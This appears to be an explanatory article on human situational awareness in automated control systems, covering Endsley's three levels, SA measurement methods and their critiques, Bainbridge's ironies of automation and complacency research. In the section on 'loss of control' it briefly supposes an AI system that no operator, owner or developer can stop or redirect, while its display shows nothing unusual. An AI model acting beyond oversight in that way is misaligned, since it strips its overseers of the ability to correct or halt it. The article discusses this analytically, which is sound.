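# Human operator situational awareness and the risks of low visibility in automated control systems

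## What is situational awareness, and what does an operator of an automated system do?

Situational awareness (SA), also written "situation awareness", is a person's current knowledge of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what will probably happen next. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, apply the term to pilots, anesthetists, power-grid controllers and others whose decisions depend on facts that change quickly. SA is especially important for people who supervise automated systems, because the machine does the routine work and the person has to notice when it goes wrong and step in, sometimes after hours without having to make a decision.

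US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) researchers examined 155 reports of events on helicopter air ambulance flights from 2013 to 2023. They cited situational awareness more often than any other human factor, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware*.

### From working the valve to watching the controller

A tank at a water treatment works might need to hold between 2 and 4 meters of water. Water flows in through a valve, and customers draw it off at a rate that varies through the day. Under manual control, an operator reads the gauge, compares the reading with a target of 3 meters, and opens or closes the valve by hand. A few minutes later the operator reads the gauge again, because the last adjustment has changed the level and the new level determines the next adjustment.

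Engineers call this cycle a control loop. The water in the tank is the process. The gauge is the sensor, which measures the state of the process. The controller compares the measurement with the target and works out a correction, which the actuator, here the valve, carries out. In the manual version, the operator is the controller and also turns the valve by hand.

A machine can do the same job with very little arithmetic. A simple automatic controller makes its correction proportional to the error: u = K(r − y), where r is the target level, y is the measured level, K is a constant that engineers choose and u is how far the valve moves from its usual opening. With a target of 3.0 meters, a reading of 2.8 meters and a K of 50 percentage points per meter, the controller opens the valve 10 percentage points beyond its usual opening. Because the formula uses the measured level, a gauge stuck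 at 3.0 meters leads the controller to make no correction, whatever the actual level.

Computers began to take over loops of this kind in the late 1950s. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, an unsigned online summary of work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, gives the same example of a tank kept at a set level, where the computer took over continuous adjustment and the operator began monitoring instead. Sheridan calls this new job supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic controller, monitors it and takes over when needed. He divided it into planning, teaching the computer (usually by programming it), monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. At the treatment works, the supervisor might plan to fill the tank overnight, enter the target levels, watch the trend, switch the valve to manual if the level drifts, and choose better targets the next night.

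*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an early drawing of this arrangement by Sheridan and his co-workers. A loop of sensors and actuators runs without a person, and a longer circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. The operator of the tank now depends on this longer circuit for nearly everything he or she knows about the water. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warned designers that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The operator no longer turns the valve, but has a different task with its own demands.

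### The three levels of awareness

Most later work uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situational awareness (SA). *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) describes three levels of SA: the perception of elements in the surroundings "within a volume of time and space", the comprehension of what they mean, and "the projection of their status in the near future".

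Suppose the tank's supervisor looks at the screen at two in the morning. The level is 3.6 meters and rising, the display shows the inlet valve 20 percent open, and little water is leaving the tank. Noticing these values is perception. The supervisor also knows, though the screen doesn't show it, that a 20 percent opening just balances the outflow on an ordinary night. Comprehension is using that knowledge to conclude that more water is coming in than the valve position can account for, perhaps because the valve has jammed further open than the display shows. The level has climbed 10 centimeters in each of the last few quarter-hours, and projection is estimating from this that it will reach the 4-meter limit in about an hour. If a technician needs 40 minutes to reach the site, the supervisor has about 20 minutes to call one.

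Endsley identified attention and working memory as the main limits on this process, since people can look at only a few things at once and hold only a few in mind. She hypothesized that people get around these limits by using goals to direct their attention and mental models to understand how a system behaves. The supervisor's rule about the 20 percent opening is part of such a model, and it lets the supervisor recognize a fault from three numbers that would otherwise seem unrelated. A wrong model can lead people to misread information that is in front of them. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) analyzed a German hospital report in which intensive-care staff received a patient with a type of syringe pump they did not know. The pump held a catecholamine, a drug that acts strongly on the heart and blood pressure,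 and the patient accidentally got a large dose. The analysts judged that the staff could have read the rates and drug names but misunderstood how the pump operated.

Researchers still use the three levels three decades later, although they disagree about what situational awareness explains. A 2026 review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, applies the levels to people who operate vessels remotely.

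### Which level fails

*Sources of situation awareness errors in aviation* (Jones and Endsley, 1996) used Endsley's taxonomy of SA errors to classify errors from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US scheme. About 76 percent were failures of perception, in which the pilot missed a fact. About 20 percent were failures of comprehension, in which the pilot had the facts but misunderstood them. Only about 3 percent were failures of projection.

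SA errors are distributed differently in anesthesia. Schulz and his co-authors took 200 consecutive eligible cases from a German incident-reporting system, and two experts judged whether an SA error lay behind the critical action in each. They found SA errors in 163 cases: 76 at the level of perception, 63 at comprehension and 24 at projection. These are roughly 47, 39 and 15 percent of the SA errors, which is the fair comparison with the pilots. The coding rule assigned a chain of related errors to its most basic level, which if anything favored perception, so the rule is unlikely to explain the gap between the two professions.

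Both sets of figures are approximate. The two experts in the German study at first agreed on the level in only 67 percent of cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Both studies also relied on voluntary reports, and people may find it easier to report that nobody read a dial than that nobody made a forecast.

Endsley's taxonomy also defines "perception error" broadly, covering cases where a person failed to look at the data, where the data were hard to detect, and where the data were not available. It therefore puts an operator who ignores a gauge in the same class as one who never had a gauge, though the remedies have little in common.

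### Degrees of automation

The tank's controller automates almost everything between the gauge and the valve. Other systems automate less, or a different part of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages.

| Stage | What the machine does | At the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Senses and gathers data | Measures the level and flows, and displays them |
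| Information analysis | Combines data, infers, predicts | Calculates when the level will reach 4 meters |
| Decision selection | Chooses or recommends an action | Recommends closing the valve by 10 points |
| Action implementation | Carries the action out | Moves the valve |

Automation can be weak or strong within each stage. For decisions and actions, the paper draws on a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4, it suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person. At level 10, it acts without regard to the person.

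Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the tank's supervisor has gone to answer the telephone, a level 5 system leaves the valve where it is, while a level 6 system moves it. Level 5 requires a person to respond before the system acts, but that person may approve the action without checking anything.

The degree of automation depends on which stages the machine performs and how much of each. A display that predicts an overflow and a controller that quietly prevents one may both count as advanced automation, but they leave the operator with very different work. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models built on the stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions often fail to match observations from real plants. The stages are still a convenient way to describe what a machine does,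 but whether they predict how its operator will perform is an empirical question.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators often describe an operator's position as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A person "in the loop" takes part in each cycle of control or decision. Wilson and colleagues observe that "on the loop" usually means a person could intervene but does not have to. "Out of the loop" has a less settled meaning. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt, Louw and colleagues (2019) found no consensus on how to define or measure it, although researchers on automated cars use the term frequently.

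Their own proposal classifies drivers by whether they physically control the vehicle and whether they monitor the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. A driver who has handed over the steering but still watches the road is on the loop. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel.

That last case shows why the phrase is ambiguous. A control loop carries measurements from the sensors to a controller and instructions back to the actuators, and a person in that loop affects what happens. A colleague who promises to keep someone "in the loop" is promising only to pass on news and doesn't expect the person to act. Wilson and colleagues separate these two meanings. They note that when Endsley wrote of poor "out-of-the-loop" performance in her experimental work with Esin Kiris, she was mainly concerned with the loop of information. The out-of-the-loop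 problem is that people who monitor automation are less able to notice its failures and take over.

A person at the water tank can easily be in one loop without being in the other. A supervisor who follows the trend on the screen has left the control loop but is still in the information loop. An operator who turns the valve by hand but relies on an alarm to monitor the level is only in the control loop. Either of them could satisfy a rule that requires "a human in the loop", so the rule doesn't specify what the person knows or can do.

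### Visibility, agency and control

Three narrower terms avoid the ambiguity. Visibility is how much of the system's true state the operator can learn from the available signals. Agency is the operator's practical power to intervene, which requires authority, time, skill and physical or technical means. Control is whether an intervention brings the system to the intended state.

Visibility is a property of the system and its displays, while SA is something a person has or lacks. Good displays do not guarantee awareness, since the operator may be looking elsewhere, but a person can hardly be aware of a fact that no signal conveys. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, gives an idea of what visibility requires. It states that an automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation.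 The tank controller might meet the output requirement by showing the valve position and still leave the supervisor unaware of the target level.

Any one of the three can be missing while the other two are present. One of the German hospital reports describes a case in which visibility was missing. After an uneventful anesthetic, staff moved a patient to another location without a monitor, because the operating room had no transport monitor and fetching one took time. The first systolic blood pressure measured afterwards was 60 mmHg, about half a normal value. An anesthesia team has the authority and skill to treat low blood pressure, which usually responds to treatment, but during the transfer the team had no reading to act on.

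Agency can fail in equally ordinary ways. Suppose the supervisor at the treatment works sees on an accurate display that the tank level is climbing, and knows that closing a hand valve on the inlet pipe would stop it. The valve is behind a locked gate, and the contractor who holds the key is two hours away, so nobody can reach the valve before the tank overflows.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) discusses control using the example of a diagnostic system whose conclusion a physician disputes. It says the system must let the physician change the result and must then apply the change, and it warns against designs in which an algorithm overrules the human adjustment. In such a design, the physician can see the error and has the authority and the means to enter a correction, but the correction has no effect. A tank with a worn valve has the same problem mechanically when the supervisor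 orders the valve shut and the motor turns, but water continues to leak past the seal.

Liu and Xu use "control" more broadly. Their "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates over autonomous weapons, combines human understanding, the ability to intervene and responsibility that investigators can trace to a person. This broad meaning suits a statement of what society should demand, but the narrower terms are more useful for finding out why a particular intervention failed, because a missing monitor, a locked gate and a worn valve need different repairs.

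### Three meanings of "loss of control"

People use "loss of control" for at least three different events. In engineering, it often means that a process has left its safe limits, as when the tank overflows. Aviation investigators use it this way when an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, whether or not the crew recovers it.

It can also mean that an operator is unable to correct the process, which may happen while the process is still within its limits. If the data link to the treatment works fails at midnight, the supervisor in a distant control room can no longer adjust anything, but the automatic controller may hold the water at 3 meters until morning. An overflow can also happen when the supervisor had the means to prevent it but did not notice the rising level.

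In debates about AI, the phrase often refers to a system that no one, including its operator, owner and developer, can stop or redirect. Liu and Xu come close to this meaning when they call for reasonable human supervision of AI to keep people from "losing control over technology". Such a loss of control is broader than the one caused by the failed data link, where a technician can still drive to the site and close the valve. An AI system could also be out of everyone's control while performing its assigned task well, and the operator's display might then show nothing unusual.

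## How is situational awareness measured, and do the measures hold up?

Researchers cannot observe situational awareness (SA) directly, so they infer it from people's answers to questions, response times, self-ratings, or eye and brain activity during a task. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, counted 38 measurement tools and found only limited evidence that most of them are valid or reliable. Much of the research and most of the debate concern SAGAT, SPAM and SART.

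### Freezing, probing and self-rating

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, normally requires a simulator. Researchers work out what an operator needs to know for each goal of the job and turn those needs into questions. While the operator works, the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning and blanks the displays. The operator answers questions from memory, and the simulation then resumes. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record of the true state.

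The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by the psychologist Francis Durso and his co-workers, leaves the simulation running and the displays visible, on the reasoning that an operator who can find a number at a glance does not need to memorize it. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when he or she has time. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the time from hearing the question to answering it correctly measures SA.

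The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a self-report measure. After the task, the operator gives ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), four the attention the operator had available (S, for supply), and three the operator's understanding (U). The score is SA = U − (D − S), which ranges from −14 to 46.

Suppose a trainee faces the same tank of rising water in a simulation. When the simulation is frozen, the water is at 3.6 meters and about an hour from reaching the 4-meter limit. The displayed valve opening of 20 percent cannot explain the rise, and a technician needs 40 minutes to reach the site.

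| Level of SA | Question | True answer | Trainee's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the water level? | 3.6 m | 3.6 m | 1 |
| Perception | Does the display show the valve more than half open? | No | No | 1 |
| Comprehension | Is the tank filling? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Comprehension | Does the displayed valve position explain the change in level? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Projection | Will the level reach 4 m within 90 minutes? | Yes | No | 0 |
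| Projection | Would a technician called in 30 minutes arrive in time? | No | Yes | 0 |

The trainee scores 2 out of 2 for perception, 1 out of 2 for comprehension and 0 out of 2 for projection. This breakdown is more informative than the total of 3 out of 6. Larger digits would hardly help this trainee, but a display that showed the predicted level might help a good deal.

SPAM could give a different result. With the trend line still in view, the trainee might work out that the level will reach 4 meters, but take nine seconds where an experienced colleague takes three. SART could differ even more. After a quiet shift, the trainee's ratings might total 18 for understanding, 5 for demand and 20 for supply. That gives a score of 18 − (5 − 20) = 33, which is high even though the trainee is about to flood the site.

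Each method has drawbacks. SAGAT interrupts the work and depends on memory, and few plants or airlines could freeze a real operation to use it. A SPAM question may draw the operator's attention to something he or she had missed, and a busy operator may answer slowly for reasons unrelated to awareness. SART is cheap and doesn't interrupt the work, but its formula includes workload, so a calm shift can raise the score even if the operator knows no more about the situation.

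### Do higher scores go with better performance?

If SA matters as much as its theorists believe, people with higher SA scores should perform better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) reported an average correlation with performance of 0.459 for SAGAT and 0.411 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two methods are close on this criterion.

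Endsley developed both the three-level theory and SAGAT, so outside checks of her figures are valuable. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, went back to the papers she had used and objected to how she had combined them. She gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if even one of its correlations was statistically significant in the expected direction, and she left nonsignificant correlations out of her averages.

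The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations for each SA measure. If the true correlation were 0.29, a study of that size would have about a 41 percent chance of detecting it in any one test. The chance of at least one significant result in three independent tests would be 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 percent. Even if the true correlation were zero, about one paper in seven would get the full score by chance. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 to pass the one-tailed test at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the averages of significant results are also unlikely to be small.

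Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 correlations they reported in detail. The average correlation between SA scores and performance fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squared, these correlations mean that SA scores account for about 8 percent of the variation in performance instead of about 21 percent.

Endsley justified the selection by saying that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". That is a fair point, since knowing the fuel level need not help a pilot tune a radio. But researchers have to decide which pairs are relevant before they see which are significant, or the results cannot count against the theory. The figure of 0.29 is also rough. The reanalysis kept 79 correlations from papers that treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent. It also had to omit results reported only as "not significant", and this omission probably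 pushed the average up.

A larger and newer synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and again found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. The association therefore seems real, though weaker than Endsley's averages suggest. It does not show that raising operators' SA will improve their performance, because skill may improve both.

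*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice because it has the most extensive evidence of validity. This second endorsement of SAGAT is not fully independent, since part of the evidence comes from Endsley's own meta-analyses.

### People's judgments of their own awareness

Endsley also compared objective and subjective measures of SA across 37 studies, and *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reports a "very poor correlation" between them. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some of the studies found a moderate correlation between SART and the question-based measures, but most found no significant one. Self-ratings seem to follow confidence and workload more closely than knowledge. They also follow success, so people whose task turned out well may rate their awareness highly even when they knew little.

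This matters outside the laboratory because operators use the same judgment of their own SA to decide whether to look again. Endsley writes that people who believe their SA is poor tend to act cautiously and gather more information. This habit protects them only if the belief is roughly accurate. A supervisor who is mistakenly sure that the tank is steady most needs to open the trend display but sees no reason to.

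Operators have trouble correcting misplaced confidence in their awareness because they get little feedback on what they missed and cannot easily notice missing information they never knew about. Poor awareness also has no bad consequences most of the time, because the automation usually copes. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 percent believed Autopilot improved their SA, while 45 percent reported increased complacency. She suggests that SA becomes more variable with an autopilot because drivers are free to look around, and sometimes do, but may also let their attention drift.

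The weak correlation between self-ratings and quiz scores is only limited evidence that operators can't sense their own lapses. People use rating scales differently, and a short quiz measures knowledge with some error. Both would lower the correlation even if individuals could sense their lapses fairly well. Still, such a weak correlation gives little reason to trust an operator's feeling that they understand the situation.

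### Estimating awareness without interrupting the work

Researchers cannot blank the screens in a working control room to quiz the staff, so they have looked for signals they can collect while the work continues. Such signals need to be checked against a more direct measure. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviews the studies that make this comparison.

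In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), Smith, Endsley and Clark had 31 participants, seven of whom had flown aircraft, work for 24 minutes on a simplified flight simulator. (The second author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) Participants watched dials, took over steering when the autopilot failed, answered radio calls and balanced fuel between tanks. Six sensors recorded their brain activity (in two ways), eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance.

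The simulation froze after every trial of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, and each participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, six for each level of SA. Guessing would score about 3 out of 6, and the average was 4.87. The researchers adjusted for difficulty by subtracting from each answer's score (1 or 0) the proportion of participants who got that question right. If 90 percent got a question right, a correct answer therefore scored 0.1 and a wrong answer scored −0.9. To reduce noise, they averaged the adjusted scores over three successive trials.

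They tested the predictions on withheld data using Q², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| What the model predicted | One model, all six sensors | A model per sensor, combined | Brain waves and eye tracking only |
|---|---|---|---|
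| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total SA | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Models trained on shuffled scores did worse than guessing the average, so the signals carry some information about SA. Smith and colleagues caution that this information may not yet be enough for real-time use. Every participant contributed data to both the training and test sets, so we cannot tell from the results how well the method would work on someone whose data was not used in training. Because of the averaging, neighboring scores shared trials, which may have further inflated the apparent accuracy of the predictions.

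Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, used 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants to identify 11 factors that affect SA, including training, stress and the quality of the interface. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes whose probabilities are updated as evidence arrives. Experts judged how strong the links were, and measurements of skin conductance and pupil size updated the estimates of stress and attention. The team tested the network with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, during a simulated steam generator tube rupture that lasted about 25 minutes.

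The network's estimate of the probability of adequate SA drifted down from 0.778 to 0.762, staying within about 2.2 percent of the SAGAT scores. However, those scores ranged only from 0.778 to 0.791, and a constant guess of 0.78 would have been closer at every point. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the network could detect an operator whose awareness had collapsed. The paper also doesn't explain why its method describes two pauses for SAGAT questions while its results give SAGAT scores for four phases.

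Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict overall SA from the 11 factors, and its average error was 13.8 percent. The scores it predicted were SART self-ratings, so it estimates how aware operators will say they are. Endsley's 37 studies give little reason to think such ratings measure what operators know. An alarm based on the network could fail to sound when an operator is confident but misunderstands the situation.

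### Is there one thing to measure?

Nadine Sarter and David Woods called SA a critical but ill-defined phenomenon in 1991. Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, took up their complaint at a 1993 conference (proceedings edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce as *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*). He found that researchers had variously defined SA as knowledge, as a skill and as a "sixth sense". The definition affects the test, because researchers can measure knowledge by asking what an operator knows at one moment, but to measure a skill they have to watch how the operator finds things out.

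Endsley's three levels determine what to ask about, but writing questions for each level doesn't prove that the levels are separate. In the question bank that Smith and colleagues used, asking whether a warning light is red or green counts as a perception question, while asking whether the same light is "nominal" counts as a comprehension question. Participants had learned which color was normal, so the two questions test nearly the same thing.

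Hitchcock also worried about scoring people against the experimenter's picture of the world. An aircraft at 5,000 feet above sea level may be only 2,000 feet above the ground, so a question about its "altitude" has two correct answers. Careful wording fixes that example, but a list of questions that leaves out something an expert operator relies on is harder to fix, because the operator gets no credit for knowing it.

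Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more damaging objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that SA and similar terms substitute a label for an explanation. For example, investigators say that a pilot crashed because he lost SA, then cite the crash as evidence that he lost it. This explanation is circular, and no accident could contradict it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, in an article whose title calls SA, mental workload and trust in automation "viable, empirically supported" constructs. They argued that researchers can measure SA separately from performance and make falsifiable predictions about it. Performance does not always reflect SA, since a supervisor may know exactly when a tank will overflow but be unable to reach the valve, or may doze through the night while the controller keeps the level correct. They also argued that the concept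 helps with diagnosis, since poor SA requires different remedies from excessive workload.

The reply succeeds for experiments. A SAGAT score is recorded before anyone knows how the trial will end. The link with performance could have disappeared when Bakdash and colleagues restored the nonsignificant results, but it shrank to a moderate size instead.

The reply is much weaker for accident reports, because investigators rarely have quiz answers from the crew a minute before the crash, and they judge awareness knowing how the flight ended. Analysts who sorted aviation and anesthesia reports into perception, comprehension and projection errors faced the same problem. Their categories may describe the cases well, but the counts cannot show that poor SA caused the outcomes. Hitchcock doubted that people in such accidents ever had no picture at all of the world around them, and thought they usually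 had a wrong one. An investigator who takes this view can use "loss of SA" as a heading for the finding, but has to explain it by saying which fact the crew had wrong and what evidence shows it, such as a recorded remark or an instruction that made sense only under the mistaken belief.

Neville Stanton and others argue that awareness belongs to a whole system of people, tools and displays, rather than to one person, and arises from the exchanges among them. They call this distributed SA. At the treatment works, a technician may know that the inlet valve sticks, the supervisor may know that demand is about to fall, and a computer may hold the record of last week's levels. A SAGAT test of either person would give a poor score, even if a single telephone call could combine this information in time.

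This view explains a gap in the methods. Salmon and colleagues, in *Situation awareness measurement*, reviewed techniques, including SAGAT and SART, for military command and control, where many people and machines share the work. They concluded that no valid and reliable technique yet existed for such settings. But the distributed account can make a system sound better informed than it is. The record of last week's levels is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and if nobody makes the telephone call, the supervisor still doesn't know that the valve sticks.

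## Why does automation reduce what its operator knows?

People who run a process by hand learn about it as they work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes this source of knowledge and leaves operators with the jobs that depend on it most. She wrote mainly about process plants, but researchers have since applied her argument to aircraft, ships and cars.

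### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who regards people as slow and unreliable will automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operator. The designer doesn't choose these leftover tasks to suit people's strengths, so they may be an arbitrary mix that the operator gets little support in doing. At the water treatment works, the controller might keep the tank level steady on ordinary nights and leave the supervisor to handle burst pipes, jammed valves and restarts after repairs.

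Once a task is automated, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can detect abnormal readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

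Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If the computer works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the designer may have installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for those decisions, so Bainbridge called the person's task of checking them "an impossible task".

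Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill deteriorates with disuse, especially the fine judgment of how much to correct and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. A supervisor who takes over the tank's valve and sees the level start to swing may not know whether the cause is a fault or a clumsy correction.

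Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. They learn this by acting on the plant and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, made up of conclusions and predictions rather than raw readings. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm does not have that time.

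These weaknesses matter most when an operator takes over, because something has usually gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives people a task that only someone already in control can do. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

Some of these premises were better supported than others. Experiments supported the limit on vigilance, and several studies had compared experienced and inexperienced operators, but Bainbridge cited no study that followed operators as their skills faded. Her remarks on morale drew partly on one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

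### Accidents that fit the argument

In a 2017 review that reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch concluded that the problems she described remained unresolved. Strauch, an accident investigator who had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, had taken part in several of the investigations he discussed.

One case involved a cruise ship with an automatic navigation system. The captain and his deputy, the staff captain, set the system for a sea state that did not match the actual conditions, and the ship began to wander. They then raised the limit on how sharply the system could steer, which silenced the alarms but allowed wider turns. About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. He saw the turns growing, switched to manual steering and made them worse. The ship leaned 24 degrees, and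 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured.

The ship swung much as Bainbridge had predicted for an operator who takes over suddenly. But Strauch's account does not show that the second mate had lost a skill. He did not know which settings the captains had chosen, and a mate who steered by hand every day could have had the same trouble without that knowledge.

A 1994 crash near Columbus, Ohio, raises a similar doubt. The captain of a small turboprop airliner had twice failed qualifying flight examinations, partly because he flew instrument approaches poorly. On this aircraft, the autopilot could fly the approach path while the pilot controlled the speed. In poor visibility, he concentrated on the path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Strauch observes that automation had hidden an existing weakness, so an accident that looks like skill loss may involve a pilot who never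 had the skill.

Bainbridge also warned that calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor may be out of practice too. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, the control-room operators mistook the alarms for signs of a harmless gap in the flow. They called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

These cases show that the failures she predicted do happen, but not how often automation causes them, because Strauch selected accidents and successful takeovers rarely lead to a published investigation.

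### Vigilance and complacency

An operator may miss a failure because their attention has declined despite real effort, which is a lapse of vigilance. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) goes further than Bainbridge and argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. An operator may also miss a failure because they expect the automation to work and attend to something else. This is usually called complacency, though the word can suggest laziness in people who are busy with other work.

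Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments that help separate the two explanations. Participants used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the procedure for a test of this design with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions appeared on four gauges in every ten-minute block. The routine corrected those it detected, and participants had to press a key for those it missed. For one group, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of the 16 malfunctions caught per block for half of the group and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between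 these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks, but warned them that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the people with variable automation caught significantly more of the failures. Their detection rate exceeded 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's remained low. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

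It made no significant difference whether the constant routine caught 14 malfunctions or 9. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would form an early opinion of steady automation and stop questioning it, and the results fit that prediction. The constant group did no better at tracking or fuel management, so paying less attention to the gauges brought them no measurable benefit.

When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's pattern of reliability. This suggests that competing work mattered more in these experiments than a general decline in vigilance. The result does not overturn the older vigilance research, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and failures were frequent. Even the more reliable automated routine missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, while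 a plant supervisor may wait months for a failure.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### When is it reasonable to check less?

If an automatic controller gets one operation in 10,000 wrong, and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each operation, finding one failure will take an average of 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. The operator would spend about two working weeks looking almost entirely at correct results.

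Operators learn little from their own experience about whether checking the controller is worthwhile. If a controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each operation, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 operations is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. If it were twice as likely to fail, the chance of seeing none would still be about 14 percent. Many operators could therefore check for weeks without finding a reason to continue, and without being able to tell a good controller from one that fails twice as often.

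A check is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of a failure, L is the loss the check would prevent and c is the time the check takes, with L and c both measured in hours of the operator's time. In this example, the loss would have to exceed 83 hours. An operator can sensibly skip the checks if a failure wastes an hour of pumping, but not if it could contaminate a town's drinking water. If a check catches only half of the failures, the loss would have to exceed about 167 hours.

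Failures may also cluster, for example just after maintenance. If one operation in 100 goes wrong in that period, finding a failure takes about 50 minutes of checking. An operator who checks carefully after maintenance and lightly on ordinary nights may be using their time well.

Operators are complacent when they check automation less than its actual reliability and the likely harm from a failure warrant. For example, in 1984 the crew of a DC-10 landing at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York relied on an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. It malfunctioned, and the aircraft touched down too fast to stop on the runway. The investigators blamed overreliance on the autothrottle and noted that it had malfunctioned recently before the accident.

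It is harder to say whether the laboratory participants were complacent. A routine that misses 7 of 16 malfunctions hardly deserves trust, but any fault that participants missed corrected itself ten seconds after it began, so they may have judged correctly that a lapse would do no harm. The experiments measured missed failures. To call the cause complacency, we must also judge how much checking the task deserved.

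The 83-hour calculation also leaves out a benefit Bainbridge valued, which is that each check refreshes the operator's picture of the process even when it finds nothing wrong. An operator who stops checking because failures are rare saves time but will know less about the process when a failure occurs.

### Watching instead of doing

An operator who reads every gauge on schedule can still learn less than someone who works the valve. Adjusting a valve well requires predicting what the water will do and then comparing the prediction with the result. Someone who only watches can skip both steps. Psychologists call these two kinds of work active and passive processing.

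Endsley and Kiris tested the effect in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions, did part or all of the work. They compared levels of control, from people making the decisions themselves to full automation, by measuring participants' situational awareness and how long they took to make decisions after the expert system failed.

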